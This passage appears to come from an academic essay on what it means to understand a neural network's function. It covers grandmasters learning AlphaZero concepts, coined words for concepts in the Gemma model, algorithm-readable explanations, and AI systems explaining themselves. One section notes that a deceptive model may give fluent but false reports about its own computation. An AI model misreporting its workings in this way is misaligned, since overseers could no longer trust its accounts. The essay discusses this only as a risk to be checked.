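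Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
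|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. Only then did it move the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king vulnerable, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

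Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The gain or loss on each concept is a whole number of puzzles, and the grandmasters solved 11 more in total, so the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3.

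The researchers call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the teaching may only have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. They had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. AlphaZero's moves are also usually very good, so anyone who gets better at chess will choose the same moves more often, whether or not they understand AlphaZero better.

Even so, the study is some evidence that people can learn part of a function that uses unfamiliar concepts. The grandmasters learned by exploring the network's behaviour on inputs that someone else had chosen using its activations. Nobody stated the concepts to them, and the researchers admit that it is not clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The audience is also extremely small. The researchers chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of chess could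 learn these ideas, and other players may need a different kind of teaching.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts like these, partly because familiar words mislead. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind people that the network's concept probably differs from theirs. Words that survive tend to have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around a table would rarely apply, and "thing" conveys almost nothing.

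The three accept that people may already be able to describe any concept with a long enough combination of existing words, but argue that new words are still useful because long descriptions are awkward to combine. For example, English speakers can form "houseboat" because they have the word "house". This seems right, but the earlier counting argument still applies, and a new word is worth learning only if its concept comes up repeatedly.

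The researchers add a word to a language model by extending its vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent the new word, until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of response. Two of their three experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. For example, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, and a new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

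The third experiment went in the other direction, with Gemma scoring its own responses and the researchers training a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, and refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. People can learn something about Gemma's preferences by reading these responses. The new word makes the model's behaviour easier to explore, but it doesn't define the concept.

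A model can also describe what its new word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked Gemma what they meant. They tested the descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the words. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples, and Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83%.

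One result shows that this check doesn't measure human understanding. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Both models respond to "lack" as a request for brevity, but few people would guess that from the word, so it is a poor description for them.

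### Explanations that only an algorithm can read

The Alignment Research Center intends its explanations for use by an estimating algorithm rather than by people, because it believes that neural networks generally contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. In one version of its plan, a second algorithm builds the explanation as the network trains, in roughly the time that training takes.

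Such an explanation meets none of the three criteria. It may be as large as the network, so nobody could follow it as a statement of the computation. It describes structure in the parameters that affects the outputs, but describable parameter structure requires a description that a person can understand. The remaining criterion involves trying inputs, which is not the same as having the explanation. Replacing the person in the criteria with an algorithm would make articulable computation far too easy to meet, since a computer can already follow a billion weights. The Center therefore needs a different standard, such as matching sampling.

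People could still learn about a function by querying the estimating algorithm. The bank in the example approves a loan if 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ ≥ 5. Someone who asks how often it approves applicants would learn that it approves 75% of the possible combinations with x₁ = 1 and 12.5% of those with x₁ = 0, which is enough to see that x₁ matters a great deal. Asking about groups of inputs instead of single ones could also reveal failures too rare to find by ordinary trials. But the person would understand only the pattern in the answers, and would have to think of the right groups to ask about.

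### Understanding a function from an AI system's report

An AI system could also study a network and tell people what it finds. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose having language models explain themselves in long conversations, where the model works out what the user already knows and adapts its explanations. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that talks to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and designs puzzles to introduce a new concept gradually.

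If such a report is true, whether the listener understands the function depends on what they can do with the report. Suppose they are told that the network Gao and colleagues studied closes Python lists by averaging its signal for opening brackets. They can work out that the network will close a very long nested list wrongly, even if the report didn't mention long lists. Someone who is told only that the network sometimes closes lists wrongly can repeat this but can't predict when it will happen.

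Both listeners believe the account on trust, as a student believes Newton's law from a textbook, but they can still reason with it. A true report can therefore give someone understanding if they can follow it and draw new conclusions from it without asking the AI system again. A bare assurance that a model never approves fraudulent loans gives them only that one fact.

A false report may be as easy to reason with as a true one. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model's fluent reasons need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and think methods that inspect the network's internals may be better when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by altering the network during the conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the results. Listeners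 can test a report by trying inputs, but this helps little with a claim about rare exceptions.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* also objects that the interpretation depends on the path of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for people to check and discuss. Poor reproducibility is a problem for anyone comparing teaching methods, but it matters less for finding out whether a particular person understands the function, because two people who had quite different conversations can still answer the same questions about f.

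### Krishnan's objection

People need such different accounts that "interpretable" may not mean anything definite. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the concept lacks a clear meaning and that we can achieve its purposes in other ways.

Räz agrees that people achieve interpretability by very different means, but he denies that this makes it ill-defined, a view he attributes to Lipton. He compares it to mathematical proof. Mathematicians need different methods to prove different propositions, but they can check comparatively easily whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, it can be quite clear what someone understands about an additive model or a small tree, even though people read the two differently. He also argues, against Krishnan, that this variety is no reason to give up interpretability as a goal in itself.

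The comparison is helpful, but all proofs have to meet the same standard of valid reasoning, and a variety of methods doesn't by itself give interpretability a common standard. One possible standard is whether someone can correctly answer new questions about the function. It would apply equally to someone who reads a formula, studies a tree or solves chess puzzles.

Krishnan's point about purposes is partly right, and this reply does not answer it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could find their heart-attack model's gap between women and men by measuring its outputs, without understanding the whole function. But they had to know which groups to compare. Nobody knew to check chest pain in the pneumonia data, and people discovered its misleading effect only through curves they could read.
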